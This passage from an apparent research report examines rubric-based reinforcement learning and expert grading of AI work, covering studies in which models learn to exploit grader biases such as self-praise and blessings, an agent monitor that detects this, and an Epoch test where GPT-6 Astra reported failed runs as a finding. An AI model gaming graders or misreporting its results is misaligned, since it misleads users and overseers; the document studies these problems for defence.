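The gap is calculated from per-token logarithms so that long answers don't dominate. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write when given the rubric. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap came nearest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak.

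In the same test, before any training, the model met about 75 percent of the medical criteria by weight when it could see them and only about 25 percent when it could not. Training with the weak grader never raised the score without visible criteria above 38 percent. The model could already do much of what the rubrics required, but it had trouble knowing what a good answer to each question should include. However, a small gap between the two scores shows only that the model has learned the rubric, so developers can't use the gap to detect a poor rubric.

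### The biases that models find first

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has learned to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias. One grader scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a particular format, blessings, and praise of the answer itself. Because the researchers recorded the two scores separately, they could see when the model began to gain the bonus instead of improving its answers.

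They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks. It exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, but did not discover the blessings in the instruction-following tasks or the format in the health questions, probably because such features were rare there.

| Task | Bonus feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
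| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 20 of 100 good answers and 32 of 100 poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. Within each task, the model found biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens whatever good answers contain, so a feature as common in good answers as in poor ones spreads with the good answers until the model finds the bonus. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so ordinary training held it back for a while. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence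 for a general rule, but the order of discovery stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

The bias toward self-praise did the most harm, and it took the longest to appear. A developer who tested the grader for 300 steps would have seen nothing wrong. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. It scored 44.4 after training with a bonus for particular words, 43.2 with a bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

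Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to look for exploitation in the training records, without telling it which bias they had added. The agent compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed down when the change began. It found the exploitation in all six runs, while simpler monitors that examined each stage of training separately missed it in three. Comparing stages can help because an answer that praises itself may look harmless until someone notices that hardly any answers did so 400 steps earlier.

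### A rubric with too few penalties

Even a perfect grader would leave the second fault, which we would expect if, as Sadler argued, no list of criteria is ever complete. To look for it, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the strong grader and from the original model. The three panel members judged each pair of answers twice. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they did not.

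The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. All three judges agreed on the overall pattern, and the judges also preferred the original model in the other three runs. The overall decline was roughly twice as large in medicine with the weak grader. In science with the strong grader, the decline was small, but the judges still preferred the trained model only 37.6 percent of the time.

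The rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had an AI model classify 12,956 criteria. Presence criteria, which give credit for including something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while absence criteria, which give credit for avoiding errors or other faults, carried 8.6 percent. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent by weight, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

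Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This resembles the increase in volume from the analyst on piece rates, but here the extra material was often relevant and the rubric required it.

The judges' instructions probably made the reversal larger. The judges had no rubric for the particular question, but their list of dimensions included conciseness, and Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than the share of claims that were wrong. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has 1 error and rates about 5, while an answer with 30 claims has 3 errors and rates about 3. As the model met more presence criteria, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion hardly changed. Counting errors is defensible, because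 a patient who acts on a false claim may not care about the proportion. But the lower rating does not mean that the model had become more likely to get any given fact wrong.

On HealthBench questions, the same medical model showed a weaker version of the effect. Among the questions on which the judges had a clear preference both times, they chose the trained model 68 percent of the time with the rubric and the original 57 percent of the time without it. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's better balance, since criteria of absence carry 22.5 percent of its weight. That balance could affect the judgements made with the rubric, but it can't explain why the judges without the rubric favored the original less strongly, because they never saw HealthBench's criteria and the model had not trained on them. A simpler explanation is that training lengthened the answers to these questions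 by only two-thirds.

Presence criteria are correlated with worse answers, but testing whether they cause them would require training the same model on the same questions with differently balanced rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues also had only one training run for each setting, and only AI models judged the trained models' answers. Doctors or patients might have valued completeness more. Still, the same three models judged the answers with and without a rubric, and their judgements with it differed sharply from those without it, so the rubric must have left out things they otherwise considered important.

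### Adding the missing criteria

The ibuprofen example suggests giving rubrics more penalties. Gunjal and colleagues had already included some, which they called pitfalls, and found that removing them left the HealthBench score at 37.2 percent. They suspect that the AI model that wrote the rubrics could not foresee the errors that mattered. The test may also have hidden a benefit, because three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards answers for what they include.

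*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a rubric's missing criteria by attacking the rubric before training starts. An AI attacker tries to write a bad answer that will earn full marks. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the rubric was revised.

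The repaired rubrics, which were hardly any longer than the originals, picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time across nine sets of comparisons, compared with 70.1 percent for the originals and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Most of the gain depended on having the attacker write out the bad answers. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7 percent. The researchers then trained three small models on 2,000 ordinary chatbot requests. On a test that adjusts for length, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 28.9 percent to 30.2 percent with the original rubrics and to 33.6 percent with the repaired ones.

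This remedy best suits the fault in the ibuprofen rubric, since the long, misleading answer is what an attacker would look for. But nobody has yet reported whether it prevents the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in medicine. Confirming a medical defect takes more knowledge than spotting that Paris is not in Asia, and if the AI judge fails to identify a false claim, the rubric stays unchanged.

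Developers can also update rubrics during training by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into new criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend trying this because a model may develop habits that nobody foresaw. An update can respond to what the model actually does, which an attacker has to guess. But scores from different stages of training are then based on different rubrics, so a rising score is even harder to interpret.

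Another change is to make some criteria essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an answer zero if it fails any essential criterion, however many others it meets. The blockers in FrontierCode work the same way. If avoiding misleading advice were essential, the long answer about ibuprofen would score zero. Yu and colleagues also use code to check criteria where they can. An AI model extracts a value from the answer, such as a date, without seeing the correct one, and code compares the two. On 15 tests that combine images and text, models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained on final answers alone, and up to 4.7 points higher than the untrained model. Medical advice contains fewer facts that code can check, so the gain there might be smaller.

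### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave the rubric as it is but hide a different random part of it at each training step. With a dropout rate of 50 percent, about half of the criteria count towards the reward at each step. The same criteria apply to all the answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable. They aim to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion every time, such as opening each answer with a tidy list to earn credit for being "well-organized".

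The mathematics partly supports this idea. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one through a single criterion worth 6 and the other through six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of counting, both leads average 3 points. But the first lead is either 6 or 0, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in many ways. The researchers treat this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

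They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini scored the trained model on new questions. The table gives these scores.

| Questions and method | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
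| Science, 50% dropout | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The scores rose and then fell, much as they did when Gao and colleagues optimized chatbots against learned reward models. Dropout reduced the fall but did not prevent it, and it hardly changed the peak. Stopping the science run without dropout at its best point would have produced a model that scored about ten points higher than the average late in the run with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who don't have a stronger grader they can use to decide when to stop.

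Hiding criteria works less well when some of them are redundant. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has an even chance of being hidden, both are hidden in only a quarter of the steps. Grouping similar criteria and hiding them together raises that to a half, and in the experiments it improved the scores further. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it put more pressure on the criteria the model was already exploiting.

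Random dropout can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote. If the ibuprofen example leaves out the penalty, the misleading answer meets every criterion, so it scores at least as well as the sound answer no matter which criteria are dropped.

### Bringing in experts

The comparison by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that writing all the rubrics would not be the best use of doctors' time. Rubrics that an AI model derived from reference answers did about as well as the doctors' own, and better than rubrics written without a reference answer. Expert knowledge seems to have helped, whether it came as a good answer or as a list of criteria.

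In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard use experts both to develop a rubric and to check it. Their model rewrites people's questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts grade about 100 rewritten questions and explain their grades. The researchers turn the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, which an AI grader applies. Before training, they check that the grader ranks good and bad rewrites in the order the experts prefer.

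The rubric, combined with an automatic measure of whether the search succeeded, improved search results by up to 6.7 percent compared with a reward that recorded only success or failure. The experts' contribution may not explain all of this gain, because any sensible score with finer steps might have helped. A group of answers that all get the same score gives GRPO no training signal, and this happened in more than 93 percent of groups with the success-or-failure reward and in 56 percent with the combined one.

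Checking a rubric against experts before training takes little effort and would catch criteria that were wrong from the start. But the experts would see only answers the model wrote before training. In the medical experiment with the weak grader, the problem appeared after hundreds of training steps, so experts would have had to read answers written during training to catch it.

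## Professional deliverables: grading by experts

A doctor can check a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen in a minute or two, but a legal brief, a sales forecast or a factory layout takes much longer to check, and two very different versions may both be good. In GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals judge such work as a whole by comparing a model's version with a human expert's.

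### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. The researchers looked at the occupations in each sector that consist mainly of computer work and picked those whose workers earn the most in total. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and journalists. People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

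Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and the deliverable that the expert produced. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible customer. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and a few take weeks.

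For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI recruited more experts as graders. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables, and explains the ranking. Examiners use the same pairwise comparison for essays, but here the model's work is always compared with a professional's. This gives the score a reference point that a scale of essays lacks, because a model that wins as often as it loses is doing about as well as the professionals.

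The graders could sometimes guess whose work they were reading. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Anthropic's Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

A single win rate also combines different qualities, such as accuracy and formatting. Among the models of 2025, GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 for the look of its documents and slides. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to check its files before submitting them, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The graders were right to penalise the squares, since a client would object to them too, but the higher win rate did not mean that GPT-5 had become better at law or accounting.

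### What expert grading costs

Each comparison took a grader more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three deliverables from each model for each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, the comparisons for one model would take one expert about a year of full-time work, and the first results covered seven models. Experts took longer, 109 minutes on average, when they graded a task for the first time. That time cost $86 at the median wages for their occupations, and Patwardhan and colleagues think such experienced people would probably cost more.

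Doing the average task took an expert 404 minutes, so checking a model's attempt took about a quarter as long as doing the work. This limits how much time a model can save. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, checks the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time in minutes is

model's time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404,

where *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human version. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and won 39 percent of the time, so the total comes to about 360 minutes. The table compares the models' speed with that of an expert working alone, first without any checking and then by this formula.

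| Model | Win rate | Speed without checking | Speed with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

Newer models have since overtaken these four, but the formula still applies. With these checking times, a model that was as fast as GPT-5 and won every comparison would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast.

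The calculation is unfair to models in one respect, because a deliverable that loses may still be usable. Other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work and most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29 percent of it as bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3 percent was catastrophic, a category that covers faults such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A win rate counts a slightly dull report and a dangerous one as the same loss, and the time-saving formula leaves out the harm that catastrophic failures cause.

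Expert grading would be a slow and expensive source of rewards for training. The coding example earlier in this report involved 160,000 attempts. Grading them at an hour each would take 80 years of full-time work and cost about $7.6 million at the wages above. A large AI company could afford that and hire many experts at once. But the model cannot learn from a batch of attempts until experts have graded it, so 600 rounds of training with an hour's wait in each would take at least 25 days, even with experts on duty day and night.

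Developers could instead fit a reward model to a smaller number of expert comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers did little better than chance. One expert grading full-time for a year would supply about 2,000 comparisons.

### What 71 percent agreement means

To calculate agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and ½ for a tie. For two experts' verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ on the same deliverable,

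agreement = average of (1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|).

Two graders score 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and ½ if one chose a win and the other a tie. Agreement between experts averaged 71 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from two graders tossing coins. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 averaged 66 percent agreement with the experts.

Graders are more likely to agree when one side usually wins. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked its work at random that often would agree 78 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models approach human quality, graders should therefore agree less often, even if they are just as careful.

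The gap between 71 and 66 percent also looks smaller than it is. Suppose all pairs are equally difficult, graders make independent mistakes and there are no ties. Two experts who each side with the majority view in about 82 percent of cases will then agree 71 percent of the time, since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. To agree with such experts 66 percent of the time, the automated grader must side with the majority in about 75 percent of cases. It is then wrong in 25 percent of cases, while an expert is wrong in 18 percent, so it makes about 40 percent more mistakes than an expert.

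For a benchmark, 71 percent is adequate, because the nine verdicts on each task and the large number of tasks average out most of the random errors. But the errors still pull win rates towards 50 percent. If experts err 18 percent of the time, a model whose work is actually better on 30 percent of tasks will win about 37 percent of its comparisons. This overstates the win rates of models that are worse than professionals and understates those of models that are better, but it doesn't change the models' order.

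The same graders would have a harder job in training, where they would compare the model's attempts with each other. Those attempts usually resemble one another more than they resemble a professional's work, so agreement would probably fall below 71 percent. A consistent preference would do more harm than random mistakes, and the automated grader seems to have one. The gap between its agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with each other was widest on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a weak grader trailed a strong one by only about five points, yet most of the new credit it gave by the end of training was unearned.

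OpenAI recommends using human experts to grade GDPval and doesn't regard its automated grader as a full substitute. The grader has no internet access and handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI classed 12 of the 220 tasks as impossible to grade automatically.

### What the tasks leave out

Drucker thought the hardest part of knowledge work was deciding what the task is. In GDPval, the person who wrote the request has already made most of that decision. The model gets one attempt and can't ask the client a question or show anyone a draft. OpenAI also excluded tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, private personal information, specialised company software or conversations with other people.

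The professionals who graded the work rated 89 percent of the tasks as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear as they would expect at work. But unlike many requests that managers email, these tasks had passed through several rounds of review, partly to check that another member of the occupation could do them with the context provided.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by cutting the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to look in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's attempts, and it did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test covers only one model, now more than a year old, and does not show whether professionals would also have done worse with the shorter requests.

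### Results since 2025

In OpenAI's original results, graded by human experts, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, since much stronger models have appeared and many professionals use AI themselves.

The second change affects what the benchmark measures. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) ran five models with publicly downloadable weights on the same 220 tasks, using an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the grader. The strongest model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat experts who had worked alone about twice as often as it matched or beat experts who had used AI. The experts with AI also spent about 23 percent less time on average. A model can therefore improve steadily against the professionals of 2025 while gaining much less on the people it would replace.

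These results depend on the AI grader, and evidence of its reliability is limited. Three AI graders agreed with one another on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons. Human experts checked 32 of the verdicts on GLM 5.2 and agreed with 23, or 72 percent. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be from about 55 to 84 percent.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a rival benchmark in November 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake for tracking the most advanced models, because those models will produce their economic value in a few demanding fields. The benchmark covers 11 of these, including chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. The best model scored only 12 percent at launch. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026)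 ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it poor at software engineering.

### An employer grades the models

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, one attempt at each task, and no human help. It received about as much context as a new employee would, so it had to gather much of the context itself, whereas GDPval's full requests supply it.

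Epoch graded the results against rubrics of what it expects from employees, where 100 percent meant that it would be content to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call 65 percent "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria, so the remaining 35 percent could take much more than a third of the effort.

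One research task shows why partial credit can mislead. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too low a token budget (the limit on how much text they could produce), so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A grader counting completed steps would find an experiment, an analysis and a conclusion, but the mistake in the first step made the conclusion wrong. In a design task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

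*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the second round, which again covered six models and was graded by hand. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models met the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

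They also preferred their own output to better human work. That is a serious fault in a model that has to decide when its draft is finished, and it would be worse in a grader. If developers used such a model to reward its own attempts, it would probably give the highest scores to those that followed its existing habits. GPT-5 agreed less with experts when grading output from OpenAI's models, which may be a milder form of the same fault.

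Epoch's findings may not generalise, because the tasks come from one small organisation with its own tastes. The 17-point gap could come from a few of the 11 tasks, since a model that scored full marks on two where another scored nothing would lead by 18 points if they tied on the rest. It would also help to know how employees' own work scores when the grader doesn't know who did it, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes they reviewed. But Epoch's standard has an advantage over GDPval's, because the people who set it have to use the work.

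### Research tasks completed unaided

OpenAI has measured something close to this among its own researchers, who delegate real tasks to AI agents every day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish these tasks without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

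The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The average could therefore change because researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. With equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52 percent, and it would rise to 68 percent if monitoring made up 80 percent of the tasks.

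OpenAI warns that such changes may have affected its figures. The changes could also have held the rate down, since an earlier OpenAI report of the same name, from September, describes researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks. A doubling in seven months probably reflects some real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the data.

In the September report, an AI classifier rather than an expert panel judged success, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcomes were uncertain. This method can process far more work than GDPval's graders could. It is weakest where quality is hardest to see, because an analysis that is hard to verify is more likely to be left out as uncertain. And if a researcher accepted a flawed result without noticing the flaw, the record would probably look like success. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates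 aren't directly comparable.

The condition "without human intervention" also matters, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed at least one intervention. Counting every task that was eventually completed would have given a much higher success rate. OpenAI says that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, and that success rates could be more useful but are complex to develop and validate.

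### A ranking and an employer's standard

The same models can look almost ready or far from it, depending on the standard. Fortune (2026) reported MIT research in which AI met minimum requirements on many workplace tasks but struggled to produce good work without a person to refine it. Matching a professional in a GDPval comparison is harder than meeting a minimum, and satisfying Epoch's managers is a third standard. A deliverable can beat a professional's hurried version and still need revision before an employer would use it, or be usable even though it loses to an excellent version.

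Rankings are useful for deciding which model to try first and for tracking whether models are improving, but they are less reliable for predicting how well a model will do a particular job. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but the two roughly tied on tasks from Epoch's own work. In November, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied at the top of the index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's tasks. An employer who chose between them by the index, or by GPT-6.2 Astra's first place on GDPx, would have missed the model that did better on those tasks.

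A strict pass mark has the opposite weakness. An employer can use it to decide whether to hand over a task, but a model can improve a great deal without reaching it. No attempt met the employee standard, so counting passes did not show Fable 5.2's lead over the other models. A reward based only on that standard would have been zero for every attempt, so training could not have begun. Rewarding the better of two attempts would have let training begin, but it would also have rewarded a report that was unusable but better than the other.

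Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Dropping tasks that models already do well keeps the average score low, so anyone who looks only at that average will underestimate how much of the work has moved to AI.

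## From managing people to training AI: what the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven cases, someone wanted good work but had to use a score in its place. The table compares the work they wanted with the score they used, and the last column gives a judgement of how far the evidence can be trusted.

| Case | What people wanted | What they scored | Who graded | What went wrong | Strength of the evidence |
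|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | More valuable software per engineer | Merged pull requests | Colleagues who approved the changes | Review became less thorough | Good on volume, weak on quality, one firm |
| University research | Good research | Articles in peer-reviewed journals | Journals' reviewers | Papers grew fastest in little-cited journals | Fairly good on volume, disputed on impact |
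| Essays | Good writing and argument | Marks on a rubric, or wins in comparisons | Trained markers and judges | Rubrics omitted qualities, and markers disagreed | Very good on disagreement, mostly argument on omissions |
| AI-written code | Changes a maintainer would merge | Automatic tests | The test suite | About half of the passing changes were unacceptable | Fairly good, but few maintainers and older models |
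| Chatbot answers | Helpful, honest answers | Predicted human preference | A reward model fitted to raters' choices | Long answers, flattery, decline under heavy optimisation | Good in experiments, thinner for released products |
| Medical and scientific answers | Accurate, usable advice | Points on a rubric | An AI grader | Longer answers with more errors | Controlled, but single runs and AI judges |
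| Professional deliverables | Work a client could use | Wins against a professional's version | Experts in the same occupation | Grading was slow, and dull and dangerous failures counted alike | Good for ranking, untested as a reward |

Only some of these cases show how work changes when somebody tries hard to raise the score. Researchers followed the software company, the Australian universities, the chatbots and the models trained on medical rubrics before and after the pressure to raise scores began. The studies of essay marking and GDPval mainly tested the graders, so they show how well experts agree but not what a model would learn to do to get high marks from them.

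### The argument from management

People who cite Wells Fargo or the Australian universities as a warning to AI developers reason that any stated measure covers only some of the many attributes of good work, and that rewarding the measure draws effort towards those attributes, so the others get worse.

The cases support the claim that quality has many attributes. Sadler found more than 50 criteria in use for essays, and METR's maintainers rejected working code because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Narrow technical tasks are the exception. A program that sorts numbers has to be correct and fast, and tests may cover nearly everything anyone wants from it.

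Counts, tests and rubrics all have gaps. In the medical rubrics, criteria that gave credit for avoiding faults made up little of the total weight. Pairwise comparison fits the argument less well, because a judge picking the better answer can respond to anything they notice. Its gaps come from what judges overlook and what a reward model fails to learn from their choices. Singhal and colleagues' reward model predicted human choices barely better than chance when the answers' length was no longer a clue.

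Pressure usually raised the score, though not always by shifting effort from one attribute of the work to another. AI tools let the software company's developers write far more code while working only slightly longer hours. Australian universities doubled their share of papers in the least cited journals, but their share in the most cited ones also grew.

The claim that omitted attributes get worse has the most exceptions. A study by He and colleagues found no drop in the quality of merged code. Van den Besselaar and colleagues think the impact of Australian papers rose. Even chatbots trained only to write longer answers gave answers that AI judges preferred to the originals. But the model trained on medical rubrics gave more complete but less accurate answers, and a chatbot trained with a heavy penalty on length answered fewer trivia questions correctly.

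These results seem to differ in whether raising the score used up something that the other attributes needed. AI gave developers more capacity to write code, and the clearest loss was in review, where the company had added far less capacity. In the medical answers, each added statement was another chance to make a mistake. The argument from management therefore also needs the premise that the attributes compete for something scarce.

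### When attributes compete

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds this premise into a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world but can change it only through a robot. Because listing every attribute is impractical, the person gives the robot a score to increase that depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

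The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four amounts, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement somewhat harder, so the designers score only those two.

Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. These values are invented. For the table, suppose also that the system treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and well-being alike.

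| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises in every row, but the total value climbs to 20 and then falls below its starting point. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, the system eventually does net harm no matter which two attributes the designers score.

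They prove that under two conditions, any fixed score that omits an attribute will eventually leave the person worse off, with no limit on how much worse. The first condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, for instance because each extra unit of an attribute matters less, or takes more resources, than the last. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough for its loss to outweigh the gains. The table only partly meets the second condition, because nothing in it falls below zero. If the designers scored three of the four attributes, the system would finish with a total of 17.3, which is better than the start.

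The theorem applies however the robot works, as long as it keeps pushing the score towards its maximum. It doesn't predict how long the improvement lasts before the decline, or show which row of the table a real system has reached. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and many use a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The theorem also assumes fixed resources, which doesn't describe a company that has just bought AI tools. The robot's score measures its chosen attributes exactly, so the model doesn't cover a grader that gives credit for content that isn't in the answer.

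One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But it is hard to make a system leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to change the score as the work proceeds. At each stage, the designers should score the attributes with the highest marginal value, meaning the most value added for the resources used. In the table, they should score revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop. This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy one attribute for a tiny gain in another, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies works best in the model. The designers repeatedly score only the attributes with the highest and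 lowest marginal value and hold the rest still, which eventually leads to the best possible state.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They show that incomplete proxies with this property are very rare.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, worth 10, 9 and 2 to the user, and the proxy gives the two good answers 1 point and the bad one 0. If the chatbot always gives the same answer, this proxy is unhackable, because any change of answer that raises the score also raises the value. But chatbots choose their answers partly at random. One that gives the best answer 95 percent of the time and the bad one 5 percent of the time has an average score of 0.95 and an average value of 9.6. If it switches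 to always giving the second answer, its score rises to 1 but the value falls to 9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when every such mixture is possible, a proxy that ranks behaviour even slightly differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The average score and the average value are both weighted sums of how often the model does each thing, so if the weights point in different directions, some change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the model has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from, as with the three fixed answers.

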